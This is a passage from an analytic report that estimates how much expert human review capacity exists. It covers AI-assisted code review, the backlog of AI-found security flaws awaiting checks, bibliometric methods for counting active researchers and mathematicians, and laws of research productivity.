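| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did more work in total even though the percentages fell. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.7), slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, though some who approved a change without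 comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say.

Part of the decline in human review elsewhere may come from the habits of the people who use AI most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with a trace was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests a few very productive people account for it. The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. But people reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

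Open-source projects can't hire reviewers as easily as a company can. GitHub reports that the time needed to review contributions has in many cases grown faster than the number of maintainers, and expects the gap between contributors and maintainers to widen. It gives no count of maintainers, so the size of the gap is unknown. Some new contributions are so poor that a maintainer could write the code faster than she could correct it.

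### Security flaws waiting for a person

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses AI models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic publishes overall totals and a ledger that tracks individual findings, so outsiders can see where backlogs form.

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
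| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Flaws marked fixed | 217 |

The last two rows come from an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed 4.3% of the flaws reported to them (217 ÷ 5,083). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws with a published fix, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report. That would be 12% of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard.

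Both percentages make maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Fixing a flaw also means writing, testing and releasing a patch, so a shortage of expert judgement is only one possible cause of delay. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, which may explain why they describe the same figures so differently.

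The backlog of possible flaws awaiting human review is better evidence of a shortage. Outside firms had reviewed 5,008 by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and 6,376 by 2 November. That is 1,368 in 68 days, or about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates would take more than four years. Anthropic added 11,813 findings between VulnCheck's September and November updates, roughly ten times as fast as people checked them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

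That service sends findings that no person has checked to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had 34 reports from Anthropic assessed or in progress by early November. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor, while nine were still waiting. He therefore rejected 76% of the 25 decided reports, although outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. The two rates cover different findings, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix as valid.

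Deciding how much a flaw matters takes judgement too. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checked each flaw and prepared evidence that the maintainer could reproduce before reporting it. It reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Careful checking before a report may therefore save maintainers time, but someone else has to do that work.

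From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to deal with a serious flaw before making it public, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026). It expects other people's AI models to find the same flaws sooner, and it accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. To help, it plans to include a patch or a temporary workaround with its reports where possible.

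### What tests and AI reviewers can take over

A shortage of expert reviewers matters less if machines can check the code. Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, at almost no cost per run. AI reviewers can read every change, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly while AI took over much of the reviewing. That is encouraging, but engineers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the figure misses undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to modify in three years.

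Tests also miss mistakes in cases their writers did not think of. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to fix six serious and complicated security flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. But an engineer who knew the code could catch failures of this kind even when the patch passed its tests.

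Cryptographic code can pass every such test and still be unsafe. If a program takes slightly longer to run when part of a secret key is a 1 than when it is a 0, an attacker who times it repeatedly may be able to work out the key. A test that compares answers misses this flaw because the answers are all correct. Specialists have tools to check for it, but somebody has to know that the code needs them.

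In 2024 an attacker who had become a trusted co-maintainer of xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, hid a backdoor into those systems, partly in the project's test files. Andres Freund, a database engineer, found it because logging in to a machine was taking about half a second too long. An AI reviewer might now catch a similar attack, though one that uses the same model as the code's author may miss the same flaws.

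A few programs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, come with computer-checked proofs. As with Lean proofs in mathematics, a person still has to decide whether the statement proved is the right one. For a kernel, that means deciding what it should do when hardware fails or a user behaves maliciously, and which of those cases the proof can leave out.

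## Counting active researchers from publication databases

Researchers in almost every country publish papers, so a database of papers can give a worldwide count where surveys cannot. An active researcher is someone who has met a publication threshold in a field within a recent period, and the count depends heavily on the threshold and period chosen. Scopus, a commercial database of scientific literature, has more than 40 million author identifiers, but only about 150,000 of them have a publication in every year from 1996 to 2011.

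### The steps of a count

The first step is to choose a database. According to *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026), Scopus and Web of Science use editors to help choose what they index and to maintain author profiles, while OpenAlex, which is free, relies on algorithms to identify authors. A broader database includes more researchers, but also more people who contributed to only one paper.

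The next step is author disambiguation, deciding which papers under the same or similar names belong to the same person. Software compares names, coauthors, subjects and workplaces, then gives each supposed person an identifier. Some researchers also have an ORCID, an identifier whose record they control.

The next step is to assign each author a field. *Young male and female scientists* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2023) used the most common field among the journals cited in an author's papers. This left 9.7 million of 36.4 million Scopus authors (27%) without a field, often because two fields tied or Scopus did not cover the cited journals. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* (Mihaljević-Brandt, Santamaría and Tullney, 2016) counted anyone with at least one article in a core mathematics journal as a mathematician, and included statistics journals among the core journals.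 A statistician who designs drug trials could therefore be counted in medicine under the first rule and in mathematics under the second.

The last choices are the time period and the minimum number of papers. In a 2020 report, Elsevier, which owns Scopus, required two publications in five years. The European Commission's 2021 rule required either four papers in the past five years, or ten in the past twenty with at least one in the past five. A researcher who has published three papers, all in the past five years, is active under Elsevier's rule but not under the Commission's.

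### How far the total moves

The table follows one version of Scopus through the filters that Kwiek and Szymula applied in their 2023 study.

| Authors counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a publication up to 2021 | 43.6 million |
| With a journal article or conference paper | 36.4 million |
| With at least three of these | 12.1 million |
| Also in an OECD country and a science or medical field, with a known gender, and publishing in 1990–2021 | 4.3 million |
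| The same group, publishing in 2021 | 1.5 million |

The count in the top row is about four times the 11 million full-time-equivalent researchers in official statistics. Requiring three papers removes two-thirds of the authors in the second row. The same minimum removes a much larger share when all three papers must be on one narrow topic. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* found 14,660 authors on its topic, of whom 309 (2.1%) had written at least three papers on it.

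Germany's total, for example, depends on the counting rules. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) counts more than 1.1 million researchers who used a German address on at least one paper between 1996 and April 2020. Kwiek and Szymula count 353,821 for 1990 to 2021, because they apply the filters above and assign each person to the country that appears most often on their papers. Only 113,871 of those people published in 2021.

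The period also matters within each field. These figures cover OECD countries and authors with at least three papers.

| Field | Published in 1990–2021 | Published in 2021 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,841,930 | 690,958 | 38% |
| Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology | 710,769 | 213,039 | 30% |
| Chemistry | 290,451 | 74,312 | 26% |
| Computer science | 97,605 | 35,435 | 36% |
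| Mathematics | 59,121 | 23,243 | 39% |

Counting everyone who published over the longer period includes people who have since left research, while counting only 2021 authors misses active researchers who published nothing that year. A period of three to five years seems a sensible compromise. Comparing totals from different decades is risky because Scopus has added journals, so some of the apparent growth in researchers comes from better coverage.

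These figures also need scaling up to cover the whole world. In a later study, Kwiek and Szymula (2026), in *Survivors in science*, could infer a gender for only 71% of OECD authors, so the gender filter alone removes a large group. And 56% of authors in 2024 worked in low- and middle-income countries, according to Elsevier's *The changing geography of research* (2025). If OECD countries account for roughly the other 44%, the world totals for 2021 are:

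biochemistry and related fields: 213,039 ÷ 0.71 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 680,000

chemistry: 74,312 ÷ 0.71 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 240,000

The database figures for biology and chemistry both fall within the ranges based on the American workforce survey, 382,000 to 1.1 million for biology and 116,000 to 504,000 for chemistry. The chemistry figure is probably too low, given how active China and India are in the field. The agreement is also weaker than it appears, because the survey counted people with doctorates while the database includes students and technicians.

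In medicine, the 690,958 authors outnumber the 52,000 physician-scientists estimated earlier for high-income countries by about thirteen to one. Most must be doctors who do a little research, or people such as nurses, statisticians and laboratory scientists.

### Splitting one person and merging several

Author name disambiguation can go wrong in two ways. Splitting divides one person's papers among several identifiers. Merging, called lumping in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026), puts several people's papers under one identifier. Splitting makes the count too high and merging makes it too low when there is no minimum number of papers, but setting a minimum can reverse both effects.

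| Error | Minimum of 1 paper | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's 8 papers split into 4, 3 and 1 | Counts 3, should be 1 | Counts 2, should be 1 | Counts 0, should be 1 |
| Two people with 2 papers each merged | Counts 1, should be 2 | Counts 1, should be 0 | Counts 0, correctly |

Counting Scopus profiles can badly overstate the number of researchers, even when the profiles are accurate. Elsevier reports that more than 99% of the papers in a profile belong to the right person and that a profile contains 95% of that person's papers on average, according to *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024). But a chemist with 19 papers in her main profile and one in a stray profile would be counted twice, even though her main profile contains 95% of her work. Stray profiles typically contain one to three papers, according to *International Scientific Migration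 and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012), so counting only profiles with at least three or four papers removes most of them.

Both errors are common in OpenAlex. Porter compared its profiles with the records of 30 institutions and found that OpenAlex gave 35.1% of their researchers more than one identifier, compared with 19.6% for Dimensions, a competing database. Porter works for the company that makes Dimensions, but he describes his method in enough detail for others to repeat it. He also found 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers linked to more than 40 institutions each, which is hardly possible in one career. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that one OpenAlex profile, under the name Xiaohong Chen, has 19,030 publications, equivalent to one a day for 52 years.

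These errors affect countries differently. In zbMATH, a mathematics database, Mihaljević-Brandt and her colleagues found that authors with Chinese names often end up in ambiguous profiles because many people share a surname. Authors from former Soviet countries often have several profiles because their names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. An uncorrected count could therefore include too few mathematicians from China and too many from Russia.

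### Scientists who publish every year

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) gives the best-known strict count. It counts the Scopus identifiers with a publication in each of the 16 years from 1996 to 2011.

| Requirement, 1996–2011 | Identifiers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication in the whole period | 15,153,100 | 100% |
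| At least one in every two-year period | 465,181 | 3.1% |
| At least one every year | 150,608 | 0.99% |
| At least two every year | 68,221 | 0.45% |
| At least five every year | 15,464 | 0.10% |
| At least ten every year | 3,269 | 0.02% |

The 150,608 people who published every year wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all publications and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Their share of the work may be smaller, because a paper counts even if only one of its ten authors is in this group.

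Merging two people's records could create false members of this group, because two people who each publish occasionally may together have a paper in every year. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 of the identifiers by hand and found that each belonged to one person, but finding no errors in a sample of 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, or 21,000 of the 150,608.

In a sample of 10,000 from this group, 33.0% worked mainly in medical research, 12.0% in chemistry and 4.8% in biology, which implies about 50,000, 18,000 and 7,000 people in the whole group. The biology figure is low partly because the study counts biotechnology, infectious disease and brain research separately.

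Requiring a publication every year is too strict for finding people who can judge new work. It excludes a mathematician who spends two years on one hard proof and anyone who took a year off to look after a baby. It excluded 73,145 people who missed only one year. It may also favour heads of large laboratories, whose names go on their students' papers even if they did not check the details. The two-year version seems a better guide to who has stayed in research, and it triples the total.

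There seems to be no direct update, and Kwiek and Szymula still cite the 2014 figures in their 2026 study. The original data allow a rough projection, though. Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated how many people began a 16-year run in each year from 1997 to 2003, and these estimates add up to 146,573. They also estimated that 9,673 people ended such a run in 2010. If the same number left in each of the next seven years, the group in 2018 would be:

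150,608 + 146,573 − (7 × 9,673) ≈ 229,000

The true number may be lower, because a bigger group would lose more people each year.

The 2026 study followed people in OECD countries who first published in 2000. It found 41,424 who had at least ten papers and were still publishing between 2020 and 2023. This count includes people who went some years without publishing and covers only one starting year, so it cannot be compared directly with the 150,608.

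### Estimating the people on neither list

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many people a count has missed. Biologists developed it for animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. With people, two lists take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both

Suppose a database lists 500 active researchers in a subfield, a conference has 300 participants from that subfield, and 150 people are on both lists. The database includes half of the conference participants, so it probably includes half of all active researchers in the subfield, which makes the total 1,000 (500 × 300 ÷ 150). The two lists together contain 650 different people, so about 350 are on neither.

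This works only if being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Researchers who publish a lot also tend to go to conferences. If that raised the overlap from 150 to 200, the estimate would fall to 750, which is too low. Lists that cover different kinds of people cause the opposite error. Company chemists tend to appear in patents and university chemists in papers, so an overlap of only 75 would give an estimate of 2,000. Counting "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" as two people when they are the same person also shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate.

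ORCID is a convenient but flawed second list. Many journals collect ORCID identifiers when authors submit papers, so people who publish are more likely to have one. Coverage also varies by country. In 2016 ORCID had about a third as many profiles as there were researchers worldwide, but profiles with a current American address equalled only 8.9% of the number of American researchers, according to *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID* (2017). Estimating each country separately would help with the uneven coverage but not with the bias toward people who publish. No version of the method can count people who could not appear on either list, such as weapons scientists whose work is secret.

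### Extra names and missing experts

More people now get their names on papers without leading the research. The median number of authors per paper rose from three to five between 1991 and 2024, according to *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025). Many of these people do not publish for long. In the data for a 2014 study by Ioannidis and his colleagues, 58.2% of author identifiers had publications in only one year. Requiring at least three papers excludes most one-time coauthors, but it still counts a technician who prepared samples for three studies.

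Paper mills, which produce fake papers and sell places on the author list, add people to the count who may have done no research. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023. At five authors each, that is about 50,000 author places, few compared with the millions of active authors. But retractions are a poor measure of the problem, because some are for honest mistakes and many fake papers are probably never retracted. Requiring a minimum number of papers does little to exclude paper-mill customers, because they can buy places on several.

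Many company scientists are missing from publication databases because their employers keep their results secret. Only 1.5% of the people who published every year worked in industry, compared with 6.5% of other authors.

Journal coverage also varies by language and subject. A doctor who publishes only in Japanese may not appear in Scopus. At the Public University of Navarre in Spain, only 49% of academic staff had a Scopus identifier, according to *Los perfiles de investigación y su implantación en la Universidad Publica* (2020). Law researchers there were particularly disadvantaged because they publish mostly in journals Scopus does not cover.

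Researchers in some fields publish fewer papers than those in others. Among the people in the 2026 study who began publishing in 2000 and were still active two decades later, men had written an average of about 60 papers in chemistry and 38 in mathematics, while women had written 52 and 28. At those rates, a male chemist would reach a minimum of ten papers in about four years and a female mathematician in almost nine (24 years × 10 ÷ 28), so the same minimum excludes more early-career mathematicians than chemists.

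## Mathematics: how many people do research

Mathematics has two databases, zbMATH Open and MathSciNet, whose editors index most published work in the field and identify who wrote each paper. MathSciNet lists more than 1.3 million authors, but many of them wrote only one paper, retired long ago or work mainly in statistics, computing or physics. About 170,000 people publish work indexed in zbMATH Open in a busy year. Perhaps 50,000 to 120,000 people worldwide are established researchers in mathematics, including 15,000 to 48,000 in pure mathematics, which covers subjects studied for their own sake, such as number theory and topology.

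### Authors with one paper

Hulek and Teschke found in *How do mathematicians publish?* (2023) that about 44% of authors in zbMATH Open have just one publication. The median is 2 publications, but the mean is 7.9 because a few people publish a great deal, including one with 1,769 publications.

Some authors with only one paper published an article from their doctoral thesis and then left research. Others moved into applied work that zbMATH Open does not cover, so they may still be active scientists. Many were probably coauthors on somebody else's project. Papers in optimisation, numerical analysis and computer science now average more than four authors, compared with about 2.2 in topology or number theory. The number of authors has grown most in the areas with large teams.

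Since the database began in 1931, the number of people publishing each year has grown much faster than the number of papers. The number of established authors has grown much more slowly, so projecting the supply of expert judges from the growth in all authors would greatly overestimate it. The database's editorial policy also affects the trend. After 2010, the number of supposedly mathematical papers rose sharply, partly because some journals publish almost anything for a fee, and the database's editors responded by requiring new mathematical results.

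Hulek and Teschke plot the number of authors per year without printing the figures, but the scales of their charts give some limits. One chart's scale ends at 180,000, so no year up to 2023 had more authors than that. Another chart stacks the author counts for ten subject areas, which counts some people more than once and makes the total about 20% too high. Its scale has a mark every 50,000 and ends at 250,000. If the scale is no longer than it needs to be, the stack rises above 200,000, which is about 167,000 people (200,000 ÷ 1.2), so the year with the most authors had between about 167,000 and 180,000.

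For authors with at least ten career publications, the same method gives a stacked total that peaks between 120,000 and 140,000. Dividing by 1.2 gives 100,000 to 117,000 people. But people with many papers are more likely to work in several areas, so the overcount may be larger. If it is 40%, the range falls to between 86,000 and 100,000. The peak came some years before 2023, because many younger mathematicians had not yet reached ten papers.

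### A random sample of 401 profiles

Octavio Agustín-Aquino, a mathematician in Mexico, wanted to compare his own output with everyone else's but lacked full access to MathSciNet. He instead drew random profile numbers from a range 899,000 wide and checked whether each belonged to an author (*Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, 2026). In one batch of 500 numbers, 343 did, which implies about 617,000 profiles (343 ÷ 500 × 899,000). He continued until he had 401 profiles.

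He also made a second estimate. In his sample, 64.1% of the authors had first published before 2005. An earlier study by Jerrold Grossman, who had the full data, had counted about 334,000 authors, a total that Agustín-Aquino dates to 2005:

334,000 ÷ 0.641 ≈ 521,000 authors

The table compares papers per author in the two studies. The ninth decile is the number of papers that a tenth of authors reach or exceed.

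| Group | 6th decile | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman's authors | 3 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| All 401 profiles | 4 | 6 | 13 | 28.6 |
| The 199 who first published in 2000 or later | 3 | 6 | 10 | 18.2 |

A tenth of the profiles have about 29 papers or more, so if there are 521,000 authors, about 52,000 people have written that many. That count includes some people who have died. Agustín-Aquino came across profiles of the number theorists Helmut Hasse, who died in 1979, and Arnold Walfisz, who died in 1962. The estimate is also based on only 40 people in the sample.

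### The authors the sample missed

The baseline of 334,000 is probably a few years too old. *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research* (Grossman, 2002) already reported more than a third of a million authors, and *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network* (Brunson, Fassino and colleagues, 2012) gives 337,000 for 1940 to 2000. If the 334,000 dates from about 2000, it should be divided by 50.4%, the share of the sample (202 of 401) who had published before then. That gives 663,000 authors, much closer to the 617,000 from the first method.

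Both figures are still about half the true total, because Agustín-Aquino drew only author numbers of up to six digits, which excluded anyone with a longer one. *Who wrote that?* (2015), a blog post from the American Mathematical Society, which runs MathSciNet, shows that several authors already had seven-digit numbers.

| Date | Authors in MathSciNet |
|---|---|
| About 2000 | 337,000 |
| 2012 | 625,662 |
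| September 2015 | 767,027 |
| 2026 | More than 1.3 million |

The 2012 figure comes from MathSciNet's home page (2012), and the latest figure comes from Poser's *Verifying author identity in mathematics*. The sample's 617,000 is close to the 2012 total, so the six-digit numbers seem to have run out around then. The sample therefore missed about 683,000 people, most of them presumably newer authors.

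People who started recently have had little time to write papers, so leaving them out makes the typical author look more productive. The sample's mean is 12.4 papers and its median is 3. The Erdös Number Project, which studies co-authorship, used MathSciNet data up to 2015 and found a mean of about 7 and a median of 2, similar to the zbMATH Open figures. Agustín-Aquino attributes the rise in the deciles to longer careers, but leaving out newcomers could explain a good part of it.

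The estimate of 52,000 can be corrected for missing and retired authors. About 62,000 people, a tenth of the 617,000, have 29 papers or more. For the 199 authors who started in 2000 or later, the 95th percentile is between 21 and 45 papers, which suggests that about 10 of them have reached 29. The other 30 or so of the top 40 began before 2000. If half of those 30 are still working, 25 of the 40 are active, or about 39,000 of the 62,000. If 2% of the 683,000 missing authors have also reached 29 papers, they add 14,000, for a total of 53,000. This is close to the original figure only because the two errors nearly cancel out. The half and the 2% are guesses.

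Twenty-nine papers is a high threshold, and about 24% of the sample have ten or more, estimated from the deciles on either side. That is 148,000 of the 617,000 profiles, or 74,000 people if half are still active. If 5% of the missing authors have also reached ten papers, the total is about 108,000, within the range of 86,000 to 117,000 from zbMATH Open. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but a different guess about retirement would change it by tens of thousands.

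### Reviewers, societies and university staff

MathSciNet also has a list of volunteers who already assess research. They write short reviews of published papers, and editors expect them to have several papers of their own first. Research Information's *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians*, an interview with the executive editor, Edward Dunne, gives their number as over 27,000, up from 15,128 in 2012. Reviewers sometimes find mistakes, but their reviews mostly explain what a paper does and how it relates to other work. Notices of the AMS reported in 2022 that 24,000 reviewers covered 42,000 publications in a typical year, or fewer than two each. Many able mathematicians never volunteer, so 27,000 is best treated as a minimum.

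Society membership probably overstates the number of research mathematicians. The four main mathematical societies in the United States have over 35,800 individual members, not counting at least 10,000 students and others, according to AMS's *What Do Mathematicians Do?*. Multiplying by 4 to 6, the range used earlier to estimate the number of biologists worldwide from the American number, gives 143,000 to 215,000. But one of the four societies, the Mathematical Association of America, is mainly for college teachers, and the membership total already includes people in other countries, whom the multiplication counts again.

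Mathematics departments are easy to count but contain only part of the field. *Mathematics Turned Inside Out* (Grcar, 2011) found that American research universities have more mathematics faculty outside their mathematics departments than inside, in departments such as engineering, computer science and statistics, and that those outside do most of the research. The United States has roughly 180 mathematics departments that award doctorates. If each has 35 permanent research staff, that makes 6,300 people, and at least as many work elsewhere in the universities. This gives a minimum of 12,600 for the United States and, using the same multiples, 50,000 to 76,000 for the world.

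Two earlier figures also give estimates of the world total. Applying the same multiples to the middle estimate of 18,400 researchers with American doctorates in mathematics and statistics gives 74,000 to 110,000. Kwiek and Szymula's Scopus count of 23,243 mathematicians in OECD countries gives about 74,000 after the same corrections as for biology and chemistry (23,243 ÷ 0.71 ÷ 0.44).

| Basis of the estimate | World total | Main problem |
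|---|---|---|
| MathSciNet reviewers | 27,000 | Only includes volunteers |
| University staff | 50,000 to 76,000 | Assumes a department size |
| Scopus authors with three papers | 74,000 | Misses anyone who published nothing in 2021 |
| American doctorates | 74,000 to 110,000 | Assumes how many people stay in research |
| zbMATH Open authors with ten papers | 86,000 to 117,000 | Includes much physics and computing |
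| American society members | 143,000 to 215,000 | Includes many teachers |

The estimates run from 50,000 to 117,000, leaving out the counts of reviewers and society members. They do not all measure the same thing. For example, a postdoc with four papers would be in the Scopus count but not the zbMATH Open count. The university and doctorate estimates also use the same rough multiples to scale up from the United States. Still, 50,000 to 120,000 is a reasonable range for established researchers in mathematics, including statistics and other applied subjects.

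### Why 2026 author counts are unreliable

These counts would be much higher if they were repeated with papers from 2026. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) compares mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv in September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out any that were also listed under computer science. The number of papers more than doubled, from 3,945 to 8,203, and the number of different authors rose by 64%, from 8,267 to 13,536. The increase followed the release of AI models that can work on their own for long periods. It was large in pure subjects such as differential geometry, where the number of papers grew by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.6 in numerical analysis.

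Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in papers to an increase in the number of authors, rather than to more papers from each. But the number of authors in a month can also rise because the same people post more often. Someone who posts two papers a year, in different months, appears in one month out of six. At that rate, the 8,267 authors in September 2025 represent about 50,000 people (8,267 × 6). If those 50,000 began posting 3.3 papers a year, about 13,600 of them would appear in a typical month, without any new mathematicians.

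Some of the additional authors may be new, though. The number of papers with a single author rose by 70% within a year. Mathematicians may be using AI for work they once shared with a colleague, or people with little training in the subject may be posting proofs they could not have written alone. A count of authors would include both groups, although someone who relied on an AI system for a proof may be unable to judge that proof. A count that stops at 2025 is safer for now. From October 2026, arXiv allows each person to submit only two new papers a month, which will make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

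### How many are pure mathematicians

Both databases sort papers by the codes of the Mathematics Subject Classification. Brunson and colleagues call codes 03 to 58 pure. These include logic, algebra, number theory, analysis, geometry and topology. They call codes 60 to 94 applied, and these include probability, statistics, computing, mechanics and control theory. The boundary is crude, because a probability theorist who only proves theorems may count as applied and someone who uses differential equations to study blood flow may count as pure.

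Between 1985 and 2009, these two groups of codes each covered about half of the papers, but the pure group had less than half of the people because applied papers have more authors. If pure papers average 2.2 authors and applied papers 3.7, then with equal numbers of papers, 37% of the names are on pure papers (2.2 ÷ 5.9), counting a person once for each paper. Brunson and colleagues found that pure mathematicians write more papers each, so the pure share of people is lower still.

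The main research areas in Agustín-Aquino's sample lead to a similar conclusion. Among areas with more than 1% of the authors, the applied ones total 65%, led by operations research (8.5%), statistics (6.5%) and computer science (6.0%), and the pure ones total 12%, led by combinatorics (3.7%). History and biography accounts for about 1%. The remaining 21% have no recorded area or work in one too small to make the list. Most of these small areas are pure, including algebraic geometry, group theory and topology, so the pure share is between 12% and 34%, and probably nearer 34%.

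It should be somewhat higher among established researchers, because people who appear once as an extra coauthor are more common in applied work. But one-paper authors are common in pure subjects too. *Mapping Category Theory* (Llanos, Angarita and colleagues, 2026) covers the papers in zbMATH Open on category theory, the abstract study of how mathematical structures relate to one another. Of the 13,392 people who have written these papers since 1942, nearly half have one paper on the subject and about 8% (1,070) have ten or more. More than 1,500 people publish on it each year. Some people with a single paper are surely algebraists or computer scientists with long careers elsewhere, so it is hard to tell from these figures how many people know category theory well.

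If 30% to 40% of established researchers are pure mathematicians, there are between 15,000 (30% of 50,000) and 48,000 (40% of 120,000) of them. The arXiv figures give a rough check. The 8,267 authors in September 2025 imply a total of about 50,000 if each posts two papers a year, or 33,000 if each posts three. If two-thirds of those are pure mathematicians, which is a guess, there are 22,000 to 33,000. This estimate includes some doctoral students and leaves out older mathematicians who seldom use arXiv.

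| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All active authors | 167,000 | 375,000 |
| Established researchers | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Established pure mathematicians | 15,000 | 48,000 |

The range for all active authors depends mostly on the period counted. The low figure counts people who publish in a single busy year, while the high figure covers five years. MathSciNet has added about 50,000 authors a year since 2015, or 250,000 in five years. Of the roughly 175,000 people who publish in a busy year, about 125,000 are not newcomers. Adding them to the new authors gives 375,000, which still leaves out people who had published before and returned in only one of the other four years.

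## How unequal research output is, and the size of top-tier pools

Research output is heavy-tailed, with a few people producing a large share of the total. According to one well-known rule, 316 people write half the papers in a field of 100,000 authors, but real data suggest the number is several thousand or more. If only the most productive researchers could judge frontier work, the pools estimated so far would shrink to a small fraction of their size. The case for this limit is weak, because the number of papers people write depends on much besides their ability to judge research.

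### Two rules for a field of 100,000

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the works of 6,891 chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, using only surnames that began with A or B. He found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. If a hundred people have one paper, about 25 have two and 11 have three. Coile (1978), in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, sets out how Lotka turned this into shares of all authors. The shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to 1.645 (π²/6), so the share with one paper is 1 ÷ 1.645:

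share of authors with n papers = 0.608 ÷ n²

In a field of 100,000, about 60,800 people would have one paper and 6,400 would have ten or more.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simpler rule, that the number of authors who write half of the papers is the square root of the total number of authors. Among 100,000 authors, that would be about 316.

Lotka's law can give the number of people who write half of a field's papers only if we set a limit on how many papers one person can write. Under the law, a share of 0.608 ÷ n² of authors write n papers each, so together they contribute 0.608 ÷ n papers per author in the field. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever, so the total number of papers depends on the limit. The most productive chemist in Lotka's data, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 works. With that as the limit, people with 14 or more papers write half of the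 total, and there are about 4,300 of them, nearly 14 times as many as under Price's rule.

The two rules disagree because Price's sets no realistic limit on how many papers one person can write. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price (1976) explains that the square-root rule follows from Lotka's pattern if the pattern holds without an upper limit. In a field of 100,000 people, the top author would then have about 61,000 papers. The record Price cites is 3,904, by the entomologist T.D.A. Cockerell. Even with 3,904 as the limit, about 1,300 people would write half the papers.

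### Testing the rules

Price's rule fails for Lotka's 6,891 chemists. Under the rule, the 83 most productive (the square root of 6,891) would have written half of the 22,934 works, but half came from about 600 chemists (8.8%), based on the counts in *Frozen Footprints* (Franceschet, 2008) and the totals in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016). The top 83 wrote at most 26%. Chemists with more than 30 works wrote 3,818 between them, and there were at least 12 of them, since nobody wrote more than 346. That leaves at most 71 of the top 83, with at most 30 works each, so the top 83 wrote no more than 5,948 works.

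Modern data also contradict Price's rule. In Poland, 10% of scientists account for half of the country's research output, according to *Top performers and top journals* (2026), which cites a 30-year study by Kwiek and Roszka. The top tenth's share is often above half in some disciplines, and it has risen since 2010 in physics, energy and engineering. Under the rule, 3,900 of the 15 million authors in Scopus worldwide would have produced half of all papers from 1996 to 2011. But even the 150,608 who published every year were named on only 41.7% of those papers.

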